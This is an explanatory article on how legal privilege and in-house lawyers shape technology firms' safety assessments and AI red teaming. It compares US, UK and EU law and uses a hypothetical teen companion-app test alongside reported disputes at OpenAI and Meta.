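# Lawyers, Legal Privilege and Dissent in Technology Firms' Safety Assessments

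## Safety assessments, company lawyers and legal privilege

A safety assessment is a firm's own study of the harm a product or model may cause and whether its safeguards are enough. Social media companies assess features such as recommendation feeds and private messaging. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) assess new models, usually before release. The firm's own lawyers, called in-house counsel, often advise on the work. Their involvement matters to outsiders because legal privilege allows a person or company to withhold confidential communications made to seek or give legal advice.

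Privilege limits what regulators, courts and people who sue can learn from a firm's own files. English judges date the rule to the sixteenth century, and the modern decisions on its scope arose from foreign bribes, a fatal railway accident, a collapsed bank and a suspected breach of competition law. Lawyers apply those decisions to safety assessments by analogy, though the analogy is sometimes awkward.

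### What an assessment contains and who writes it

Safety assessments differ between firms, but most have to work out how people could be harmed through the product, how often that happens, and whether the countermeasures work. In the Stanford lecture *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, Stamos (2026) separates the measurements a platform can make on its own systems from those open to outsiders. Staff can count user reports and the actions taken on them, tag random samples of content, and track how users behave. Outsiders can crawl the public parts of a site, run surveys, or look up prosecution statistics.

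The choice of what to measure can determine an assessment's conclusion. Stamos gives the example of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The US clearing house for such material received 440,419 reports of these images in the first half of 2025. Platforms have long caught abuse images by hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints of known images. A newly generated image isn't on the list, so an assessment that counted only hash matches would show very little wrong with an image generator.

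Teams that the industry calls "trust and safety" do much of this work. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), which draws on workshops with 33 practitioners, cites a trade association's estimate that the field employs more than 100,000 people worldwide. They work in policy, operations and compliance, and in safety roles within product, research and engineering departments. The teams' structure varies a good deal between firms, partly because companies tend to set them up hurriedly after a crisis. Data scientists estimate how common a harm is, researchers study its effect on users, and investigators trace networks of abusers. AI developers also employ evaluators, who try to make a model do something dangerous, such as explain how to build a weapon, and record how often they succeed.

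Product managers decide what to do with the findings, and they have other priorities. According to Stamos, many executives see trust and safety as a cost centre that slows development and reduces engagement. So an assessment that finds a problem usually goes to someone whose plans it disrupts.

In-house counsel have a narrower role. Stamos lists their tasks as answering requests from regulators and police, spotting legal problems early, and advising product teams on existing and planned products. In a safety assessment, they may advise on which laws apply, what the firm must record or report, and whether the data fully support a statement in a draft.

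Compliance officers work close to the company's lawyers, and people often confuse the two, but their duties differ. A compliance officer checks whether the firm follows the rules, keeps records that others can inspect as proof, and reports failures to management and sometimes to a regulator. A lawyer tells the firm what the rules mean and what risks it runs, and owes it confidentiality. The lawyer's client is the company, so an evaluator who confides in the lawyer normally has no say over whether the conversation stays secret.

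Many people do both legal and business work, so courts look at which they were doing at the time. In *SFO v. ENRC* (2018), a dispute between Britain's Serious Fraud Office and a mining company, the trial judge considered emails to a qualified Swiss lawyer who was then running mergers and acquisitions. She held that he had answered as a "man of business", and that a colleague who wanted privileged advice should have written to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. American judges take a similar approach. Richardson and Ravi (2023) describe a case in which the insurer AIG's general counsel was also a senior vice president. Of ten disputed emails, the court protected the two that plainly gave a legal opinion.

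### Privilege in the United States

Courts word the American test for privilege in various ways, but it requires a communication between a client and a lawyer who is acting as a lawyer, made to seek or give legal advice. Both must intend the communication to be confidential and keep it so. The party that wants to withhold the document must prove all of this, as Richardson and Ravi stress. Federal appeals courts disagree on how prominent the legal purpose must be in a dual-purpose document, one made partly for legal advice and partly for ordinary business. Privilege does not apply if the client used the lawyer to further a crime or fraud.

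When a company is the client, courts must decide which employees' communications with its lawyers are privileged. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win business. The general counsel sent a questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 others. Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments, and the tax authority then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

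A lower court had ruled that privilege covered only the "control group", meaning managers senior enough to act on the legal advice. It feared that a wider privilege would create a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The Supreme Court rejected that test. The justices reasoned that junior and middle-ranking employees can put a company in serious legal trouble and are often the ones who know what happened. A lawyer who can speak in confidence only with senior managers will get a poor account of the facts. The same holds for a safety assessment, where the evaluator who watched a model fail knows more about the failure than the chief executive does.

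The Court declined to lay down a general rule, though. It pointed out that Upjohn's employees had talked to counsel at their superiors' direction about matters within their duties, that they knew the purpose was legal advice, and that the company had kept their answers confidential. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but complained that companies needed a clearer standard. He had a point, since the majority itself wrote that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all".

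American law adds a separate protection called work product, for material prepared because of actual or expected litigation. The Supreme Court created it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), reasoning that if opponents could read a lawyer's files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". It is weaker than privilege in that opponents can obtain ordinary work product by showing that they substantially need it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. A lawyer's own thinking gets much stronger protection, and in *Upjohn* the Court put notes of witness interviews in that category.

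### One test result, seven documents

In *Upjohn*, the Court also held that privilege covers communications but not the facts they describe, which is the distinction that matters most for safety work. Employees may refuse to say what they told the lawyer, but they may not refuse to disclose a relevant fact merely because they also told it to the lawyer.

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer runs 1,000 simulated conversations in which a user poses as a fourteen-year-old and asks about self-harm. The model gives dangerous advice in 40 of them, a failure rate of 4%. That figure appears in a series of documents over the following months.

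| Document | Protection in a US court | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The log of conversations and the 4% score | None | The developer made them to run its business, and sending counsel a copy later changes nothing |
| The evaluator's report to the product manager | None | It informs a product decision |
| The same report with in-house counsel copied in | None, as a rule | Copying a lawyer is not a request for legal advice |
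| The evaluator's confidential email asking counsel whether the firm may lawfully release the model | Privilege | It seeks legal advice, though the 4% figure it quotes stays open to discovery |
| Counsel's memo in reply | Privilege | It gives legal advice, so long as business advice does not swamp it |
| Counsel's notes of an interview with the evaluator after a family threatens to sue | Privilege and strong work-product protection | They record a confidential communication and the lawyer's own thinking |
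| A second test that counsel orders for the lawsuit | Usually work product | The other side can still get it by showing substantial need |

The rows on copying and the second test cause the most trouble. Richardson and Ravi describe a dispute in which Adidas had to hand over emails that non-lawyers had forwarded to in-house counsel without asking for advice. In another of their cases, the chief legal officer of the phone maker BlackBerry directed an inquiry into product returns, but the company lost protection for it because it would have made the inquiry anyway. A developer that routinely retests its models could face the same objection.

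At a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, the family's lawyer may ask the evaluator what failure rate the test found. The evaluator has to answer, but doesn't have to say what they told the company's lawyer about it. Litigants sometimes argue that the rule about facts also entitles them to the lawyer's papers. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on the sentence from *Upjohn* to seek notes by the county's lawyer, who had investigated her disability complaint. The law firm regards that as a misreading, because the sentence lets litigants ask witnesses what they know, while the notes are a lawyer's record of communications.

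The justices defended this arrangement by saying that it leaves the opponent no worse off than if the employee had never spoken to the lawyer. That was reasonable in *Upjohn*, where the facts were in managers' memories, the company had handed over a list of the people interviewed, and the tax authority had already questioned about 25 of them. The argument is weaker for safety testing. Nobody remembers 1,000 test conversations, so the facts are in the logs and scores, and a regulator who has never heard of the test will not think to ask about it.

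### The United Kingdom: dominant purpose and the narrow client

In English law, the privilege is called legal professional privilege and has two forms. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. Judges read "legal advice" broadly, to include advice on what the client should sensibly do in the legal circumstances. Litigation privilege also covers communications with third parties, such as outside experts, but its conditions are stricter. Litigation must be under way or contemplated, conducting it must be the sole or dominant purpose of the communication, and the proceedings must be adversarial, which excludes fact-finding inquiries.

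Once either kind of privilege applies, an English court cannot weigh it against another public interest. Willink (2005), in *Three Rivers: privilege re-assessed*, calls the protection absolute unless the client waives it or a statute overrides it. A court therefore cannot order a firm to produce privileged advice on the ground that public safety requires it.

The dominant purpose test comes from *Waugh v British Railways Board*, reported in 1980, which concerned a document much like a safety assessment. Railway officers had written a report on a fatal accident, as the Board required after every accident. The Board wanted the report equally to improve railway safety and to prepare for litigation. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the report was not privileged because litigation was not its dominant purpose. A technology firm that assesses every major launch would have trouble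 explaining how its reports differ from the Board's.

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *SFO v. ENRC*, reversing the trial judge. ENRC had hired lawyers and forensic accountants after a whistleblower alleged wrongdoing, and the judge thought the company was mainly trying to find and fix its own problems. The Court of Appeal said that when a company faces a clear threat of criminal investigation, finding out what happened and avoiding prosecution can be the same purpose. Together with *Waugh*, the decision suggests that routine pre-launch assessments will rarely attract litigation privilege, but an inquiry into a serious incident may well do so if prosecution is in prospect. A platform that faces constant lawsuits could try to argue that litigation is always in prospect, but that argument is hard to make for a document the firm would have produced anyway.

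English law takes a narrower view than *Upjohn* of who counts as the client. The bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, and the government set up an inquiry into how the Bank of England had supervised it. The Bank assigned three officials to deal with the inquiry and instruct its solicitors. BCCI's creditors later sued the Bank and asked for documents that other Bank employees had written for those solicitors. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Court of Appeal ordered disclosure because it considered only the three-person unit to be the client and everyone else at the Bank to be, in effect, a third party.

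If the evaluator in the example emails in-house counsel to ask whether the release is lawful, the email would be privileged in an American court. In an English court it may not be, unless the firm has given the evaluator the task of seeking legal advice on its behalf. The judges in *SFO v. ENRC* declined to reconsider this rule and said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

In *Aabar v Glencore* (2026), the High Court relaxed the rule in one respect. Papers that members of the client group write for the dominant purpose of getting legal advice are now privileged even if they never reach a lawyer. Legal Futures' *High Court broadens scope of legal advice privilege* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning that a client's working papers are the "mirror image" of the lawyer's and deserve the same treatment. But the narrow definition of the client group survives, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Court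 confines effect of Three Rivers (No 5)* (2026) notes. Most of a safety assessment is written for operational or compliance purposes, and Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026) note that such documents do not become privileged because someone later seeks legal advice on them.

### The European Union: who employs the lawyer

EU legal privilege does not cover a company's communications with lawyers it employs. In 2003, European Commission and British officials inspected the UK premises of Akzo Nobel, a chemicals company, for evidence of anti-competitive practices. They copied two emails between the managing director and the company's coordinator for competition law, an employee who was a member of the Dutch bar. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the company's claim that the emails were privileged. Communications are privileged only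 if they relate to the client's rights of defence and the lawyer is independent, which the Court defined as having no employment relationship with the client. The coordinator's bar membership and professional ethics did not make him independent, and the Court added that his role as coordinator tied him more closely to his employer.

In the example, Commission competition inspectors could read in-house counsel's memo on whether the release is lawful, even though it is about the best-protected document on the list in New York or London. Advice from an outside law firm could stay privileged, but only if the lawyers are qualified in the European Economic Area, so advice from an American developer's American law firm would not be protected.

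In-house lawyers have lobbied to change this while the Commission revises Regulation 1/2003, which governs its competition investigations. According to Hogan Lovells' summary of the submissions, they argued that the regulation leaves companies largely to judge their own compliance, that in-house lawyers act as "guardians of compliance", and that a lack of privilege discourages frank internal assessment of risk. The Commission's competition department rejected the idea in a policy brief of 10 November 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *EU competition law investigations* (2025). Goodwin (2025) objected that large companies can route sensitive questions through outside counsel while small ones often cannot, so protection depends on what a company can afford. This objection is good for small businesses but much weaker for the largest platforms and AI developers. Mayer Brown (2026) expected a draft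 of the revised regulation in the first half of 2027.

*Akzo Nobel* is a competition case, and safety assessments in Europe mostly fall under other laws. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New commentary on EU legal professional privilege* says nobody has yet confirmed how the rule applies under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, or the AI Act. The firm advises businesses to assume that their in-house lawyers' communications may not be privileged under either. Ireland, where the firm practises, is one of only five member states whose national law allows privilege for in-house lawyers.

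### Confidential advice and what regulators need to know

The argument for privilege is that it encourages companies to seek legal advice and investigate their own conduct. Companies face so much regulation that they constantly ask lawyers how to obey it, and the *Upjohn* justices thought they would ask less, and reveal less, if the answers could be used against them. The US government replied that fear of liability already gives companies reason enough to seek advice. The Court answered that they might still seek it but would investigate less deeply. The judges in *SFO v. ENRC* said more bluntly that, without privilege, a company might be tempted not to investigate at all. Neither court offered evidence of how large the effect is. It is a plausible inference about how managers behave.

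In a later round of the BCCI litigation, Lord Phillips, then one of England's most senior judges, wrote that it was hard to see why talking to a solicitor should be privileged when nobody expects litigation, since people would still need their wills drawn up even without privilege. The House of Lords disagreed in 2004, relying partly on the reasoning in *Upjohn* that confidential advice helps people keep to the law, which benefits everyone.

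Regulators' need for information is just as real. Only the firm can make the best measurements of harm on its platform, and a regulator cannot reproduce them with surveys and a web crawler. Employees could fill some of the gap, but Blackwell observes that strict non-disclosure agreements and fear of layoffs keep many of them quiet. Firms could also share privileged material voluntarily, but in the United States, showing it to one agency usually waives the privilege against everyone else.

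The arguments for privilege and for disclosure conflict less often than they seem to. Firms will mostly run the tests they need to build a product, or that the law requires, whether or not the tests stay secret, so privilege over them would add little candour and greatly disadvantage outsiders. *Waugh* and the BlackBerry ruling fit that reasoning. The incentive argument is much stronger for a voluntary inquiry into suspected wrongdoing, which a company can decline to start.

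It is harder to tell whether privilege covers an evaluator's opinion than whether it covers test results, because the answer depends on whom the evaluator tells and why. If an evaluator writes "I would not release this" to a product manager, a court can order the firm to produce the message. If the evaluator writes the same sentence only to in-house counsel, in a request for legal advice, an American court will probably protect the message. The evaluator would still have to admit to that view if asked under oath, but someone outside the firm would have to know to ask.

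## Taking legal advice before the assessment begins

Lawyers have the most room to shape a safety assessment before anyone has run a test or drafted a finding. Upfront legal advice, given at this stage, covers the firm's duties, the limits on the work and the records staff must keep. Perkins Coie's *Online Safety Risk Assessments Have Arrived* (2024), a law firm's guide for online platforms, starts with guidelines for preserving privilege, before any decision about whom to consult or what to test. Perkins Coie's reason is that recent investigations have relied heavily on companies' own documents. A safety team needs a lawyer to explain what it has to do as well as to protect documents.

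### Questions for counsel

Suppose a hypothetical firm plans to launch an AI companion app for teenagers, a chatbot that acts as a friend. A filter scans users' messages for signs of self-harm and, when it finds them, replaces the chatbot's reply with crisis support. Under the firm's launch policy, the filter may miss at most 5% of such messages in testing.

In-house counsel should first establish whether the law requires an assessment, and separately whether the firm's own rules do. Perkins Coie found new assessment duties in Australia, Ireland, the UK and several US states, though such lists go out of date quickly. A company policy, a contract or a public promise may require an assessment where no statute does. If a lawyer says only that "the law doesn't require this", a busy executive may take it as permission to skip the assessment.

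The source of the duty determines what the assessment must cover. In the UK, according to Perkins Coie, a service where users share content with each other must assess how its design, user base and algorithms affect the risk of 15 categories of illegal content. That duty could apply if the companion app let teenagers share their chats, and a team that had planned only a self-harm test would then have to assess other risks too.

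Staff also need to know what they may write, and the advice should be mostly permissive. A researcher should record how many messages the filter missed and what they think of the result, including "I would not release this". They should leave out opinions on legal liability, which they aren't qualified to give and which a court may later treat as an admission. Counsel should explain the difference with examples, because just warning staff to "be careful what you write" will lead a junior researcher to write less about everything.

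The list of what to keep should include the test messages, the filter's responses, the version of the filter and the scoring rules. In the United States, a firm that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant documents, and a judge can penalise it for deleting them. Its lawyers therefore have to decide early whether they expect a lawsuit. A firm that later claims work-product protection from a certain date will have trouble explaining why it was still deleting files after that date.

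Finally, counsel should establish who decides whether to launch, and it should be someone other than counsel. A lawyer who approves or blocks a product is making a business decision, which weakens any claim that the surrounding documents are legal advice. Giving a lawyer that decision also leaves the safety team unsure whom to argue with.

The answers work best in two documents. A short instruction from the head of safety or compliance can set out for staff which tests to run, what to keep and who decides, and anyone may read it. Counsel's reasoning about legal risk can go in a separate privileged memo. If the firm has only the memo, most of the team will hear about counsel's advice second-hand.

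### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute at OpenAI

In 2023, a dispute arose at OpenAI over second-hand legal advice. The company shared a deployment safety board with its partner Microsoft to review new models before release. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. According to that account, chief executive Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal team had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel denied saying this.

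Murati later gave her version under oath, in a recorded deposition that lawyers played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

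Neither report gives Altman's account of the conversation. The jury's rejection of Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) didn't settle what Altman had told Murati, because the suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. Murati called her criticism "completely management related", and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive.

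The evidence against Altman is Murati's sworn testimony and the lead counsel's reported denial. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, repeated the allegation in a memo to its directors, but this adds little weight because he testified that he heard it from Murati and never asked Kwon. Altman may have made an honest mistake, if a lawyer said that no law required the review and he took that to mean that the company's own process didn't require it either. Nothing in the reporting shows that this happened, but a written answer from Kwon to both executives would have ruled out such a misunderstanding.

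The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, considered a decision to skip the review "not crazy" but objected to the misreporting of the lawyer's opinion. The post also summarises another *Journal* finding, that Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 and the director Helen Toner found that it had approved only one. An approval register that directors could read would have settled that question quickly, without anyone disclosing privileged advice.

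### A pass at 4% and a failure at 12%

At the invented firm, the safety team runs its test on the companion app. The filter misses 40 of 1,000 messages about self-harm, or 4%, which is within the 5% limit. One researcher thinks the test messages sound as if adults wrote them, so the researcher collects 200 messages written in teenage slang. The filter misses 24 of them, or 12%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval, the usual statistical margin for samples of this size, is about 3% to 5.4% for the main test and about 8% to 17% for the slang. The app's miss rate in use would depend on how often teenagers use slang when they write about self-harm, so neither test gives that rate directly. If the main test contained no slang and *s* is the share of real messages that use it, the overall miss rate is 4% × (1 − *s*) + 12% × *s*, which exceeds 5% when *s* is more than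 one eighth.

Nobody at the firm knows *s*. Pooling the two samples gives 64 misses in 1,200, or 5.3%, which is just over the limit, but that figure depends on how many slang messages the researcher happened to collect. So the product manager who says the filter passed and the researcher who says it isn't safe for its intended users can both be speaking in good faith.

The firm could have organised this work in three ways:

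- It could put the whole assessment under privilege, with outside counsel hiring the testers and receiving every result.
- It could run an ordinary assessment, accepting that a court may see it, and seek legal advice in separate messages.
- It could run two parallel tracks, an ordinary one for the launch decision and a privileged one in which counsel commission their own tests to judge legal risk.

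### What law firms advise on privileged red teaming

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. Lawyers took an interest in it because it leaves a long written record of a product's faults. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke acknowledge that this record gives companies a reason not to write things down, since an opponent in court could use it to prove that the company knew of a flaw.

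Their remedy is the two-track structure, in which different teams do the legal and the business testing, and the legal team looks only for regulatory and liability risks. Outside counsel should ideally run the legal tests. If counsel hire technical experts, the engagement letter should state that the work will help counsel give legal advice, and the firm should choose a different vendor from the one that did its business testing. Reports should tie each finding to a legal consequence and go only to employees who need the results to deal with those legal risks.

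The lawyers acknowledge that this plan has limits. Writing while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force, they said that no court had directly ruled on whether privilege covers red teaming. They thought a claim would probably succeed where counsel directed the tests in order to advise on particular laws, such as by testing a hiring tool for discriminatory output. They thought a claim was less likely to succeed for general performance testing, and warned that routinely involving counsel in tests with no legal dimension could weaken it. Even if a claim succeeded, employees could still be questioned about the faults they had learned of.

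*Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the law firm DLA Piper, describes how lawyers would do the testing. The lawyers first list the areas of law that apply to the product and sort the risks into categories. They then write prompts for each category, question the model much as they would a witness, and score its answers from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical). Another model turns the successful prompts into thousands of variants, and a third, trained on the lawyers' scores and written reasons, grades the replies. The lawyers check a sample of the grades and report the worst responses to the developers.

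Lawyers who write the prompts themselves may have a better claim to protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors' lawyers tested ChatGPT before suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A federal judge in California treated the lawyers' prompts as opinion work product, which is strongly protected, because the choice of questions revealed the lawyers' thinking. But those tests were done to prepare for a lawsuit, and a developer's tests before a launch usually aren't.

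The advice about regulators is harder to follow. Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to share nothing from privileged red teaming with regulators or the public, or as little as possible, because partial disclosure can waive privilege over the rest. Perkins Coie notes that regulators expect to review a platform's documented findings and safety controls. A firm with a legal duty to show regulators its assessment can't rely on a wholly privileged one, so it will need one that isn't privileged.

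### How American courts treat two purposes at once

A safety assessment can help a firm both obey the law and build a better product. Two rulings show the range of American appeals courts' views on such dual-purpose documents.

*In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) arose from work for the US military in wartime Iraq. A former employee of the contractor KBR alleged that the company and its subcontractors had inflated costs and accepted kickbacks, and asked for the records of KBR's earlier internal investigation. The trial judge concluded that the records weren't privileged because KBR had investigated to satisfy its own policy and federal rules requiring defence contractors to have compliance programmes.

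The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set that ruling aside. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an internal investigation, even if a regulation also required it. The court thought that looking for a single primary purpose is often futile when the purposes overlap. KBR's law department had run the investigation. Many of the interviewers were not lawyers, but they worked at the department's direction, and employees knew that the department was looking into something sensitive.

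The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied a stricter test in *In re Grand Jury* (2021). Prosecutors wanted documents from a company and a law firm about a client under criminal investigation. The firm had given the client legal advice on tax and had also prepared tax returns, which courts don't regard as legal work. The judges looked at the primary purpose of each communication and upheld an order to produce the disputed documents. They saw some merit in the Washington court's reasoning but said that it concerned corporate investigations, and that the choice between "the primary purpose" and "a primary purpose" would matter only in close cases. The Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal and heard argument in January 2023, but dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding which test applies.

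KBR's victory is of limited help in the companion app example. KBR's lawyers were investigating suspected fraud, whereas the filter test is a routine check that the launch policy requires, and a product manager uses its results to decide whether to ship. Even a judge who followed the Washington court would want to know what legal question the 1,000 messages were meant to answer.

The privilege test also depends on where the lawsuit is filed and what type it is. When a family sues under state law over a death, a federal court normally applies that state's privilege rules, so neither appeals court's test may govern. California's courts, for instance, focus on the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client. A firm that designs its assessment around the Washington ruling risks being sued where that ruling does not apply.

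### Three reports on data breaches

After a data breach, a firm has to find out what happened so that it can repair its systems and prepare for lawsuits, and it usually hires outside investigators to write a report. Judges have had to decide whether the firm's opponents in court may read that report. The argument in these cases is mostly about work product protection, which doesn't cover a report that the firm would have commissioned in similar form even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

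Target, the American retailer, won most of a privilege dispute in 2015. Hackers had stolen its customers' card data two years earlier, and banks sued. One team from the telecoms company Verizon investigated the breach for the card networks, while another helped Target's lawyers understand it so that they could give legal advice. A magistrate judge privately examined the disputed documents and protected most of those from the lawyers' investigation. The banks could still learn the facts from the ordinary investigation, because they already had access to evidence from it. But the judge ordered Target to hand over emails in which its chief executive had updated the directors on the breach, because they contained no legal advice.

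In 2020, the bank Capital One lost its attempt to withhold a report on a data breach from the people suing it. It had kept the security company Mandiant on retainer for years before a hacker took data on about 106 million people in 2019. The bank then hired a law firm, which signed an agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, except that Mandiant would report to the lawyers. Capital One paid at first from the existing retainer, which it had classed as a business-critical expense rather than a legal one. It later gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The judges concluded that Mandiant would have written much the same report without any lawsuit.

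In 2021 the law firm Clark Hill lost its attempt to withhold a report on a data breach. Hackers had obtained confidential information about a client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, who sued. The firm said it had followed the two-track model, with its usual security vendor handling the business side and a consultancy, Duff & Phelps, working for outside counsel. Judge James Boasberg found little evidence that the vendor had produced anything comparable to the Duff & Phelps report. That report was the only full account of the breach, Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI, and it made detailed recommendations for improving security. The judge also rejected a claim of attorney-client privilege, because the firm had wanted the consultants' expertise in security rather than help in understanding legal advice.

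Target succeeded with two investigations that had different purposes, so its success doesn't show that a second contract is enough. Eichen and colleagues sensibly recommend using different vendors, but Target used two teams from the same one. It mattered more that someone other than the lawyers had produced a usable account of the facts. Clark Hill named two vendors but had only one report.

### The companion app under each structure

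| Structure | The 4% and 12% results | Main legal weakness | Main cost to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole assessment under privilege | Both go to outside counsel | The launch policy requires the test anyway, so the firm resembles Capital One | Engineers may not see the messages that the filter missed |
| Ordinary assessment, separate legal advice | Both stay in the safety team's files | A court can order the firm to produce both results | Staff may hesitate to run or record an awkward test |
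| Two parallel tracks | Both stay in the ordinary files, but privilege may cover a later slang test for counsel | The tracks must differ in fact, as Clark Hill's did not | Bad news may build up on the privileged side |

Under the first structure, counsel must choose between helping to fix the filter and protecting the report. The engineers who maintain the filter need the 24 missed messages to find out why it failed, and the app remains dangerous if counsel withhold them. But if counsel circulate the full report to everyone who can help, the firm's position starts to resemble Capital One's, whose report had reached about 50 employees. Work that an American judge might protect could also lose its protection in London or Brussels if the firm relies on staff outside the client group or on in-house counsel.

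Keeping legal advice separate from the assessment is the simplest arrangement to defend. The researcher puts the slang result in the ordinary file and emails counsel to ask whether the firm may lawfully market the app as safe for teenagers. Privilege would probably cover that email and the reply in the United States. But if a teenager is later harmed, the family's lawyer can show a jury the 12% and the date the firm learned of it. The firm's best answer would be a record of what it did next, which it can use freely because it never claimed that the assessment was secret.

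With two tracks, the researcher's test still belongs to the ordinary one, because the researcher ran it as part of the team's work. Counsel could commission a larger slang test to judge the firm's exposure under consumer protection law. Suppose that test also came out at 12%, and the firm made only the 4% result public. Eichen and colleagues warn that courts are more likely to find that a company has waived privilege when it discloses the favourable part and withholds the rest. More importantly, parents would be misled about the app.

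For a routine launch, an ordinary assessment with separate legal advice is the best default. A privileged track is worth the expense when the firm suspects it has broken the law or when someone has threatened to sue, but the engineers still need a usable account of the fault.

### Whether early advice narrows the study

The case for early advice is partly practical. A lawyer who explains the legal duties at the start can point out harms the team had overlooked and stop staff from deleting records they must keep. Clear rules may also make researchers more willing to write down bad results. Someone who doesn't know whether they may record a 12% miss rate is likely to mention it only in a meeting. Early advice also gives counsel less reason to rewrite findings at the end.

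Critics can answer that a lawyer who arrives before the research will influence which research happens. The white paper by Blair and colleagues illustrates this, although it presents the method as a strength. Its method starts with a list of legal risks, so it tests a shopping site's chatbot for consumer protection and product liability risks but mostly not for violations of insurance law. That makes sense for judging legal exposure, but on the companion app it would find harms that resemble existing lawsuits and could miss a harm that no law yet names, such as teenagers gradually ceasing to see their friends.

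The method can also widen a study. The lawyers test for careless users as well as malicious ones, and the automated stage produces far more prompts than a small team could write. It would have caught the slang problem only if someone had thought to write a slang prompt, and a lawyer is no more likely to do that than a safety researcher.

Caution can narrow an assessment more subtly. If counsel tell the team that every result may end up in front of a jury, the researcher may never collect the 200 messages, even if nobody forbids the test. Outsiders would struggle to detect the loss, because a court can order a firm to list the documents it withholds but not the tests its staff decided against running. This also makes it hard to say how often it happens. Both this worry and the opposite claim, that privilege encourages firms to test more, rest on incentives that the lawyers themselves describe.

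A firm can reduce the risk by having the safety team write its test plan before it meets counsel, and by letting counsel add tests but not remove any. The person responsible for the launch could still drop a test, but would have to record the decision and a reason in the ordinary file. At the companion firm, the line "200 messages in teenage slang" would then stay in the plan after the first meeting with the lawyers unless someone put their name to its removal.

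## How lawyers' review changes research and drafts

Lawyers can change a safety assessment after researchers have agreed on a plan. They can refuse a study, alter its questions, limit the data staff collect or keep, edit the conclusions and decide who may read them. They can also encourage staff to send ordinary work through counsel so that the firm can claim legal privilege over it. Former Meta researchers have given a detailed public account of lawyers reviewing safety research, which Meta disputes. The best evidence on routing work through counsel comes from judges who heard competition cases against Google.

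### The Meta researchers and the company's reply

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers accused the company of suppressing and altering research on harm to its users, especially children in virtual reality. They took the allegations to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), a press release from Whistleblower Aid, which represents them.

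Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September. Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and led research on the safety of its VR products. Savage worked there from 2019 to 2023 and led research on young VR users. Both say the rules tightened after Frances Haugen, another former employee, told Congress in 2021 about harm to teenagers' mental health. Sattizahn (2025) writes in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that from then on, researchers studying sensitive subjects had to submit their plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer for approval at every stage.

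Meta called the whistleblowers' claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025). The company said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies in Reality Labs, its VR division, since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety and well-being. Meta also told the *Washington Post* that its lawyers offer advice and suggestions but never edit results, and that research leaders choose the studies. Savage called this "wholly untrue" in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025).

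### Refusing a study, or delaying it

In her testimony, *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage says that Meta gave her a "legal counterpart" who told her what she could and couldn't study. The forbidden subjects included the kinds of harm that children experienced in VR, so she turned to public app reviews, where she found parents and users complaining about bullying and sexual approaches to children. Such reviews can show that a harm occurs but not how often, because most users never write one. When senators asked her how common the abuse was, she could only estimate.

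Lawyers can also stop a study by delaying it. Meta was planning to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, and Savage wanted to do research with children aged 10 to 12 first. She says counsel took several months just to identify a way she might be allowed to do this, and never gave permission. Lawyers have good reason to be careful about research on children this young, but a firm that finds the research too difficult should hesitate before selling headsets for them to use.

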